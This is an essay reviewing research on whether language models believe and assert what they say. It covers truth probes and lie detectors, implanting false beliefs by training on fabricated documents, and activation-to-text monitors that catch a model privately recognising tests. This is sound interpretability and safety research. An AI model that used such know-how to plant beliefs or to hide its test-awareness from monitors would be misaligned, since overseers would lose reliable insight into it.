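von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth or deception on models playing 15 characters whose views contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each model answered about 100 questions per character, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant.

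If each answer keeps its own prompt, a probe can succeed just by detecting that the prompt describes a flat-earther. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the flat-earther's prompt. The assistant's answer should still score higher if the probe tracks truth, but the flat-earther's should score higher if it tracks the speaker's views.

They added three tests, each setting truth against one rival property. In the first, the prompt contains wrong answers and a rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer more probable than the right one. In the second, the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but who may or may not say so. The third asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compares "(13)" with "[11]", so that only the wrong answer has the right format.

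The table gives the AUROC of four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, a probe favoured the false answers.

| What the probe learned from | Both answers after the character's prompt | False answer more probable | Speaker believes the falsehood | False answer follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
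| Honest and dishonest answers to one prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first three probes come from earlier work or adapt it, and all three scored false answers that followed the prompt's instructions above true answers that did not. Von Klinski and colleagues developed the probe in the last row. They trained it partly on questions that the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, with the answers still labelled by fact. Its perfect score on the last test is therefore unsurprising, but its score on the characters is more informative because its training included no characters. A model playing a flat-earther evidently still carries information about what it would otherwise have said.

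There are probably other properties that the representation could be tracking instead of truth. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on all three special tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Even the best probe in the table may track what the assistant usually says rather than what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They kept only questions on which this default answer was correct, so their tests can separate truth from what the current character would say, but not from what the assistant usually says.

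### A conversation that reverses the direction

These tests use a single question and answer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a direction through whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They began with general questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", for which "Yes" and "No" were right equally often. They recorded the activations at each possible answer and trained a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their measure of success was

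> margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, and the sum runs over the questions q. If the wrong answers score higher overall, the margin is negative.

In an initial test, the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin on new questions became negative. The direction had apparently tracked the answer the assistant was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. The researchers therefore retrained the probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the answers by whether they were factually correct. An instruction to answer backwards did not reverse the new direction.

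They then had the model process two conversations that it had not produced. In one, which had already been published, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. At various points in each conversation, they measured the margin on general questions and on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

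The margin on general questions stayed positive in both conversations. On questions about the topic it became negative, so that by the end the factual answers lay on the "false" side. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions about | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
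| What the model is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | |
| Chakras | 78% | | 0% |

The chakras result is clearer than the machine consciousness result, because people disagree about machine consciousness and the "factual" answers about it depend on the researchers' labels. And since "Yes" and "No" were right equally often, a model that had merely become agreeable would have scored about 50% on chakras, not 0%.

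The reversal did not depend on whose words the model was processing. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. They also used a dialogue, written by a language model, in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious and Gemma's turns alternate between the sides. The margin swung back and forth depending on which side's turn it was.

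Stories had much less effect than the conversations. After a transcript in which the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the direction hardly moved on questions about that topic. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. They found a similar but weaker reversal in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and little change in the 4B version. They also measured after the answer was already in the text, so the experiment does not establish that the direction causes the model's answers to change.

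### Three readings of the reversal

The simplest reading, that the conversation changes the model's view, fits the fact that only the topic of the conversation is affected, but two results count against it. One is the two-sided argument, because someone who has been persuaded does not change sides with every turn. The other is the chakras conversation, where the user announced an evaluation in one added exchange and the model criticized its earlier replies. The margin on chakras then moved much of the way back, though it stayed below zero.

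Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the model as playing a role. On this reading, the direction represents what is true from the standpoint of that role, which is the factual assistant when there is no conversation. This explains the alternation and the weak effect of stories, since the model can write about people in the sun without playing one of them.

Results with historical characters complicate this account. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Charles Darwin. They scored falsehoods that the figure's contemporaries accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05, although the model played its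 parts convincingly. The model stood by such claims just 14% of the time when questioned. A much more thorough method of training a character raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then stood by the claims 62% of the time.

So when a model plays a role, the direction does not always track what the character believes. Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, which Darwin does not speak. This does not seem to explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they put the statements in the model's turn. Long conversations may affect a model more than a description of a character does, or the two probes may measure different things.

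The most deflating reading is that the direction never represented truth. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe to ignore one kind of reversal, the opposite-day prompt, but not others. Von Klinski and colleagues' results make this reading a serious possibility, because one probe scored 0.328 and another 0.976 on the same model and the same answers. When one direction reverses, another may still separate fact from falsehood.

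I think the role-playing and deflating readings are most likely both partly right. A model could have one direction for the right answer for the role it is playing and another for the answer it would give by default, and a probe trained without conversations could easily mix the two. The obvious test is to apply the probe in the last row of the earlier table to the chakras conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues studied only single exchanges and left models that drift over long conversations to future work.

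### Facts implanted by further training

The experiments with prompts and conversations all leave the model's weights unchanged. Further training can change the text a model has been trained on, so researchers can use it to test whether the direction follows the facts or the training text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In one set of documents, cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. After training on these, the model wrote recipes with the wrong temperature and defended it in arguments. A probe trained on unrelated true and false answers usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were the most absurd claims, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse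 cube law.

The same probe gave similar results when the researchers put a persuasive case for the falsehood in the prompt without changing the weights. But those models often dropped the claim under pressure, for example when instructed to answer from common sense and first principles. A standard probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when such an instruction could make the model drop it. In the prompted models, the probe seems to have tracked what the prompt presented as true.

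This may also explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found so little movement. A prompt that describes Darwin only specifies a character for the model to play and, unlike an argument for a claim, gives the model no reason to treat the claim as true.

Slocum and colleagues then looked for any direction that could expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a claim it had not seen. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every one about events after the model's original training data ended. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems, and the generated documents contained unusually many words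 expressing surprise.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) taught copies of Qwen3-32B different accounts of why people use AI assistants. They wrote four matched sets of about 12,000 documents. In the first set, most users want to help others, and in the second, most want to exploit others. In the third, users mainly pursue their own legitimate goals, and in the fourth, they mainly just want to finish a task.

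The researchers used statements about cities and Spanish words to find a truth direction in the original model, then applied it unchanged to the trained copies. In each copy, claims from its own world scored as more true than claims from the other three. Negating the claims lowered the scores for a copy's own world and raised those for the others. The direction still separated true from false statements about ordinary facts, with a median AUROC of 0.96.

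The four accounts of why people use AI assistants exclude one another, so at least three of the copies gave their highest scores to a false account. The scores therefore show that the direction depends on the content of the training documents. Because the scores are relative, they do not show that each copy placed its own account as firmly on the true side as a fact about Paris.

The direction could still represent truth even if it marks implanted falsehoods as true. A child who grew up with a forged encyclopedia would have false beliefs, but they would still be about the world, not the encyclopedia. Tests with implanted facts can show that the direction doesn't always match the truth, but they can't distinguish a representation of truth based on bad evidence from a representation of what people say.

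### True, true according to the text, and true in the story

Suppose a timetable lists the last train at nine, but the train actually leaves at ten. The sentence "The last train leaves at nine" is then true according to the timetable but false in fact. A traveller who keeps these apart can give both the listed time and the actual time, and she will know which one to act on.

Truth in a story is a third property. A timetable describes real trains and can be wrong about them, but if a novelist writes that the last train left at nine, then it did in the novel, whatever railway records show. The three properties can't be told apart in a statement that appears without context, and researchers have trained most probes on such statements.

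*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how far probes follow the surrounding text. The prompts asked a school science question, such as when New York has its shortest days, and then labelled some relevant premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, as correct or incorrect. A model that relies on the text should give an answer less support when the premises for it are labelled incorrect, whereas the labels should make no difference to a model that relies on its own assessment of the premises.

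In Llama 2 7B, the results of one probe fell between tracking truth and tracking what the context treated as true. It gave right answers an average probability of 0.50 without the premises, 0.78 when the text called them correct and 0.59 when it called them incorrect. In another model, OLMo 7B, results for the version trained to follow instructions depended more on what the text treated as true in the later layers. The probes also responded to irrelevant text. For probes trained without premises, replacing a premise with random characters often changed the output about as much as the premise had.

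Some evidence suggests that models represent truth separately from what the context treats as true. Schouten and colleagues describe an experiment by Wentao Zhu and colleagues, who used probes to recover both what a character in a short story believed and what was true in the story. Sturgeon and colleagues found a direction that separates falsehoods a historical figure would accept from falsehoods the figure would reject, and it was almost exactly at right angles to their truth direction.

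Translating a model's activations into words provides another kind of evidence. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B false claims in a part of the prompt reserved for facts. When the model went along with a claim, it nearly always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. They also translated activations from the middle layers into words, and words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up much more often than usual. The model could thus follow a claim in its answer while representing it as false.

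Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about many false claims, always putting the claim in the same part of the prompt. After this training, new false claims produced no more of these words than true ones did. The model had learned to treat claims in that part of the prompt as true, but it could still tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, nearly as well as before.

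In a more direct test, researchers could give a model articles that assert or deny both true and false claims, then ask whether each claim is true and whether the article says it is. If the model distinguishes the two, its activations should contain separate directions that independently track the facts and what the article says. Pushing the activations along either direction should change only the answer to the matching question. The same test would work with stories.

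Separating truth from what people widely say is harder, since a model learns about the world mostly from what people say. The best test cases would be claims that most texts get wrong but that a model could correct from other things it has read. Suppose every newspaper in a country reports the wrong total for an election but prints the right figures for each district. A direction that tracks truth, at least as far as the evidence allows, would give the sum of the districts a higher score than the printed total, while one that tracks what the newspapers say would do the reverse.

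## Whether a model believes what its sentences say

To believe something is to take it to be true. A driver who believes that a bridge is shut takes that proposition to be true and goes another way. If a language model believes anything, it takes some proposition to be true, even though it reads and writes only tokens. Evidence of belief would therefore count against the view that models have nothing to do with propositions, even if a model doesn't store each proposition in a separate place.

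Many sceptics think that attributing beliefs to a model is a category error. A milder view, which Millière and Buckner call fictionalist, is that people may usefully pretend that a chatbot has beliefs. Philosophers who treat the attribution as a literal claim disagree about what would make it correct. Some think it depends on whether the model has a certain kind of internal state, and others think it depends on how well the attribution predicts the model's behaviour.

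### Belief as an internal state

One way to find out what people believe is to offer them choices. If Ann can have either a dollar if it rains or a dollar if her team wins, her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works with language models, because a model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model, and they set four standards for an internal state that could play the role of belief. A state can meet each standard more or less fully.

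- Accuracy: the state should usually be right about settled matters that the model has had a chance to learn. A state that separates long sentences from short ones fails, because it is right about such matters only by luck.
- Coherence: the state should give consistent verdicts on sentences that mean the same or are logically related, and it should also cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A state that marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false fails.
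- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whatever the subject. A state that marks truth for comparisons of numbers but not for the locations of cities fails.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, as people rely on beliefs, in working out what to write. Suppose a user who is going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and the model's advice never changes, the state fails.

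No single standard is enough. A marker for what most Westerners believe, for example, could be both fairly accurate and fairly coherent.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate. But a model's makers control all its evidence, so they could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's demon, and its false beliefs might then be reasonable. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform well. A model can meet this standard and still have some false beliefs, because the standard applies only to a suitable set of questions. For example, a model trained on forged documents could believe that cakes bake at 450°F and still meet the standard on questions about geography.

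Uniformity is the least convincing of the four proposed conditions for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a representation useful to researchers. They grant that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single state for researchers to read. So when a probe trained on statements about cities fails on long sums, the failure may only mean that the model's beliefs are hard to read.

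The truth directions that probes have found partly meet these standards for belief. They do well on accuracy and coherence for simple statements, but less well on uniformity and use.

A belief must also be capable of being wrong, and Millière and Buckner use a frog to illustrate why this is hard to explain. Some state in the frog's brain occurs when a fly passes and occasionally when a bee does. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. A common solution is to appeal to function. If evolution selected the state because it helped frogs catch flies, the state is about flies, and it is mistaken when a bee causes it.

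When a model's internal state marks "Bats are blind" as true, the state might misrepresent bats or correctly represent what people write. Pretraining favours the second interpretation because it selects states that help predict text. Millière and Buckner report an argument that post-training can give a state the function of representing the world, because raters reward factual accuracy. If the argument is right, whether a model can have a false belief about bats depends partly on its post-training.

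Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including theories based on causes and on function. They also ask whether models have dispositions to act, since in everyday psychology beliefs combine with desires to produce actions. But a small change of wording can lead a model to contradict itself, and then it is hard to say which answer it believes.

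### Belief as what makes behaviour predictable

Interpretationists think that to have beliefs is to be interpretable as having them. Donald Davidson imagined someone trying to understand a speaker whose language and beliefs are both unknown. The interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and can find mistakes only later. David Lewis proposed a different principle of charity, on which the interpreter should also attribute the mistakes she would have made herself with the speaker's evidence and training.

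Daniel Dennett applied a similar idea to machines. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves without studying its code, by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he held that a system is a believer if people can use the stance to predict its behaviour reliably and in detail.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to chatbots. On their view, as reported in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when people can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Suppose a user asks what to pack for Canberra in July, and a chatbot recommends a warm coat. If we suppose that it wants to help and believes that July is cold in Canberra, we can predict that it will advise against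 planning a week of outdoor swimming. If many such predictions succeed, and no simpler explanation predicts as well, an interpretationist will say that the chatbot believes July is cold in Canberra.

The best-known objection comes from Ned Block, who described a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. People could predict its replies by supposing that it had beliefs, but looking up entries in a table doesn't seem to involve any. Millière and Buckner point out that language models don't work like this, because they can memorize only a limited amount and write text that was not in their training data. Block's machine is a serious problem for interpretationism as a theory of belief, but it gives little reason to deny that language models have beliefs.

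### One number behind sixteen answers

Until recently, interpretationists relied mostly on anecdotes about chatbots. Smolin and Wilder designed a systematic test for yes-or-no questions. If a model has a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, that one number should predict how the model answers many different questions about the patient.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model saw a patient's medical and personal details and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and had to judge one of the players. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and had to predict which of two groups would have the higher average result.

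For each case, Smolin and Wilder gave the model 16 separate prompts. In three of them, the model had to say how likely the answer was to be yes, using a number in one, a range in another and a phrase such as "somewhat likely" in the third. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decisions came in matched sets. For example, one set included an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point if not, and a statement that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In all three, the model should answer yes when the probability is above 20%.

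They then described each case by a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For decisions they assumed that

> logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(z), where logit(p) = log [p / (1 − p)]

Each prompt has its own a and b. Because b is positive, a higher degree of belief z always makes a yes more likely. If a is 2.8 and b is 2, the model says yes about half the time when z is 0.2, 94% of the time when it is 0.5 and 4% of the time when it is 0.05. A larger b would make the change around 0.2 sharper. For the prompt that asks for a probability, they assumed that the model's answers vary around z itself.

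These restrictions matter because one number could in principle encode any pattern of answers if the decoding rule were complicated enough. A good fit with a rule this simple is better evidence of something like a belief.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the rules from one set of cases and tested them on new ones. For each new case, they either estimated z from the model's stated likelihoods and used it to predict the decisions, or estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the stated likelihoods. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values.

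For the strongest of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95. Predictions for these models stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder applied rules learned from two domains to the third, or rules learned from two ways of framing a decision to another way of framing it. Describing each case by two numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions depended more on the framing. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision without one. The gap between strong and weak models may be larger than it looks, because the analysis left out cases where a model did not give 16 readable answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, this removed more than a third of the Werewolf cases.

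The results are good evidence that strong models have beliefs in the interpretationist's sense, at least about simple questions of this kind. They also connect those beliefs with propositions, because accepting the bet, recommending a test and writing "somewhat likely" all make sense for someone who thinks the patient may well have kidney disease, even if no particular word appears in all the answers.

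The test also bears on whether models believe what they write. For the strongest models, using the stated probability alone to predict decisions gave more than 90% of the improvement over guessing that came from using all the other answers together. When such a model writes "30%", people can generally use that figure to predict its decisions about the case.

A representationalist may still not be persuaded. A hospital could program a calculator to work out a patient's risk from a formula and compare that risk with the threshold each prompt implies. One number would predict all 16 of its answers, but few people would say the calculator believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator handles only one subject, while the models behaved in much the same way with patients, games and experiments. This difference is real, but it concerns how widely the pattern holds,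 and a representationalist wants to know what produces the pattern.

The patient's details could produce much of the pattern by themselves. The model reasons afresh for each of the 16 prompts, and separate calculations from the same evidence might agree without relying on any common state. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. A further experiment could combine the two approaches by finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to z, pushing the activations along it, and checking whether the stated probability, the bets and the decisions all change together.

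The strongest models accepted and declined bets for imaginary points much as the stakes required. This doesn't show that they want points, since they may just have followed the instructions, but their choices still carried information about what they would say and do elsewhere. Representationalists therefore lose one of their reasons for setting behaviour aside, which was Herrmann and Levinstein's view that bets would reveal little because models can't be paid.

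### Credences and how to measure them

Researchers often write that a model is, say, 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. This attributes a credence to the model, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about such statements:

- Researchers generally mean them literally.
- It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
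- Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them.

Keeling and Street support the claim about what researchers mean by arguing against two other readings. Researchers attribute confidence about film directors and not only about which word comes next, so Keeling and Street conclude that the statements aren't shorthand for token probabilities. They also argue that researchers want more than calibrated numbers, citing some who want models to be honest about their own confidence and who worry that a model might only imitate a person with good judgment. This second argument works for those researchers, but an engineer who wants a warning beside doubtful answers need not care whether the model has credences.

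Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour. They think the best argument that models have credences is that credences might explain their abilities. For example, a model can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But patterns in text might also explain this. Probes don't settle whether models have credences either. If a model had something like desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions, a probe could detect truth by reading those desires. Even a state that was clearly a belief might not come in degrees, as credences do.

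Keeling and Street conclude that a single report of a model's confidence cannot directly indicate a credence, because the program draws the reply at random and the same model might have given a different figure. This is too strict if it means that one report is worthless. A bathroom scale that is off by up to a kilogram still gives a fair idea of a person's weight. How useful one report is depends on how widely the reports vary and whether they centre on the right value.

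Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. But the counts depend on settings that the user chooses, including the temperature T, which controls how random the output is. The program turns the score xₖ of each token into a probability by

> pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σ e^(xᵢ/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers and that "Yes" scores 1 point more. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 it has 88%, and at 2 it has 62%. The user can also tell the program to draw only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a limit. With a temperature of 1 and a limit of 70%, the program would then answer "Yes" every time. Presumably none of these settings changes how confident the model is.

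Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 with no such limit is a natural choice, since it leaves the probabilities as the model learned them. But they still want an explanation of why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

Token probabilities are also hard to convert into a credence. Researchers can extend the formula for P(True) to cover "sure" and other words that affirm or deny a proposition, but the formula still leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, nobody knows how to combine the two into one credence. Different wordings of the same question also give different probabilities.

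Smolin and Wilder's method avoids part of this problem because it treats every answer as an imperfect measurement and estimates what the answers have in common. They also used a temperature of 1. They found that stated probabilities predict decisions, which gives some of the support that Keeling and Street found missing. But this does not establish that models have credences in Keeling and Street's sense, since z could summarize a model's behaviour without being a state that causes it.

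### Putting activations into words

David Chalmers has proposed a research programme he calls propositional interpretability. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing, doubting or wanting it. The programme's aim is to explain an AI system by working out its attitudes from what happens inside it, ideally as a running log of what the system takes to be true and what it is trying to bring about. Millière and Buckner explain that Chalmers looks for generalized attitudes, which function like beliefs and desires but may lack some features of human ones. Researchers could then make progress without first deciding whether models have minds.

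Tools that translate activations into text are the closest thing so far to such a log. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description in English. The other copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error,

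> error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the reconstruction. The trained pairs recovered between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations, so the descriptions must contain a good deal of information about them.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model had written anything, the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended in about half of the attempts, so the descriptions have some connection to what the model does next.

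However, the training rewards descriptions only for helping with the reconstruction, and some contain false details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions for neighbouring tokens.

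The researchers also used the tool to look for cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not write this down. They acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so they could check only whether the findings varied as expected. The tool's descriptions mentioned testing more often during actual tests than during ordinary conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

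A more basic limitation for Chalmers's purposes is that a description can reveal a topic or a proposition without revealing the model's attitude to it. If the word "test" appears in the description, the model might believe it is being tested, or it might only be processing a text about tests. The rabbit seems to have been part of a plan, not a belief. Tools that produce single words are even further from providing a log of attitudes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on such a tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Finding "Sydney" and "capital" there would not show whether the model believed Sydney was the capital or was about to correct someone who did.

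Demand for these tools is still growing because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now uses monitors that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A monitor can be useful if it raises suspicion in the right cases, but attributing a particular belief to a model requires correctly identifying both the proposition and the model's attitude towards it.

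### Who the believer would be

When people say that "Claude believes" something, "Claude" could mean the trained model, whose weights are the same in every conversation. It could also mean the model together with the text of one conversation so far, or the character the model presents in that conversation.

A trained model could plausibly have lasting beliefs about general facts. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France, since she would agree if woken and asked. Similarly, a model's weights dispose it to agree in nearly every conversation. But a model that concludes from a transcript that a player called Jamie is a werewolf doesn't hold that view in other conversations.

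Smolin and Wilder tested how far a model's beliefs are specific to a single conversation. They had the models Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times without stating a probability, then asked for a probability five times after each passage of reasoning. They did this for 30 cases in each domain. In general, about half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the passages. For example, the variation would divide roughly this way if the answers after one passage were 20% and 40%, and those after another were 40% and 60%.

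They also used a model's answers after one passage to predict its other answers. The predictions were usually better for answers after the same passage, but they had some success for answers after a different one. So both the trained model and the particular conversation help to explain what a model will do. Sharing a passage may improve the predictions because every later answer can draw on the same written reasoning, much as two doctors might agree after reading the same notes. The patient's details can't explain the improvement, since they were the same throughout.

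Context can also change what a model treats as true about itself. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity, although strong evidence could do so. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed the model's belief, so its answer "I am Qwen" was mistaken rather than dishonest.

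Other prompts seem to produce only acting. Smith and colleagues describe one in which the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini's reply described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a story would, before assuring the president that all was secure. With prompts from the same collection, the model nearly always returned to being Gemini when the researchers told it to stop role-playing. The agent believes there has been a breach, but only in the way that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer. A character can believe something in this sense without anyone real, including the story's author, believing it.

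The Qwen case is harder because, if the believer is the trained model, it believes that it is Gemini in most conversations and Qwen in this one, which is not what we would expect of one rational agent. An interpretationist therefore has reason to attribute the belief to the model in this conversation, where its answers are consistent. The same applies to conversations that gradually reverse a model's answers about chakras or its own consciousness, unless the model is only playing a part. A representationalist would add that activations exist only while a model is processing some text, so any state that marks "I am Qwen" as true also belongs to that conversation, even though the weights that produce it are the same in every conversation.

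## Whether a model asserts what its sentences say

Suppose a traveller asks a chat model whether she can drink the tap water in Lisbon, and it answers, "Tap water in Lisbon is safe to drink." Even if the model believes this, it may not have asserted it. To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true, and philosophers disagree about what that requires of a speaker.

### Three accounts of assertion

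Some philosophers hold that asserting something means expressing a belief. Liars assert things they don't believe, so the account can't require the speaker to have the belief she expresses. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, describe a weaker requirement, that a speaker must be able to believe or disbelieve what she says. They quote Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1973 that a machine makes "assertions" only in an impoverished sense, because asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes.

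On this account, the Lisbon answer is an assertion only if the model can have beliefs. A chat model can write sentences that conflict with its usual answers, for instance when a prompt tells it to deceive someone. It is harder to establish whether the model decides what to say when it does this.

Other philosophers define assertion by a rule. Timothy Williamson's rule is to assert only what you know, and rival versions require belief, justification or truth. On this account, a speaker can assert something only if the rule applies to them, just as someone can play chess only if the rules of chess apply. Speakers often break the rule, so someone who passes off a guess as fact has still made an assertion, though an improper one. Whether the model can assert that the water is safe therefore depends on whether the rule applies to it, not on whether it knows that the water is safe. If the water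 is unsafe, the traveller's complaint that the answer was wrong wouldn't show that the rule applies, because she could also complain about a faulty thermometer, which isn't subject to any rule of assertion.

A third account defines assertion as taking on a commitment to defend a claim against reasonable challenges, explain the reasons for it, avoid contradicting it, and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported. Williams and Bayne observe that advanced chatbots do all this impressively well, though not perfectly. If the traveller replies that her guidebook recommends bottled water, the chatbot can explain how cities test their supply or withdraw its claim.

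However, a speaker can act as if committed without having a commitment. Someone who borrows money owes it whether or not she repays it, and a stranger who pays off her debt never owed anything. This limits what behavioural tests can show. *AssertBench* (2025) tests whether a model keeps to its judgement of a factual claim when users make contradictory statements about it. If a model drops the Lisbon answer as soon as the traveller objects, it may have broken a commitment or never had one.

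A single assertion can both aim at truth and give the speaker a duty to defend what was said, so the accounts are not strict rivals. Williams and Bayne cite the philosopher Neri Marsili for both ideas.

### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for a system to be able to make assertions. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it.

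A base model fails the requirement about function because its purpose is to produce probable text. It might continue "Tap water in Lisbon is" with a line from a travel guide or from a thriller about a poisoning, and either would serve that purpose. Butlin and Viebahn accept that further training for answers that are correct or supported by sources may give a model's outputs a descriptive function. Williams and Bayne add that people keep using chatbots partly because they are informative often enough.

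The requirement about sanction comes from the view that assertion is a social practice with norms. As Williams and Bayne explain it, a speaker is open to sanction only under three conditions:

- People keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People keep track of which chatbots are reliable. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this, since raters' judgements shape them during post-training. Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots fail the last condition, because nothing is good or bad for them.

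To show why this condition matters, the paper describes a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Users track its accuracy and it responds, but it still seems wrong to say that users sanction it or that it asserts anything. The paper suggests that a system with interests would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

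An online essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, makes a similar point about published text. Its author wants anyone who publicly asserts something to stake some reputation on it, since a listener has more reason to trust a speaker who has something to lose.

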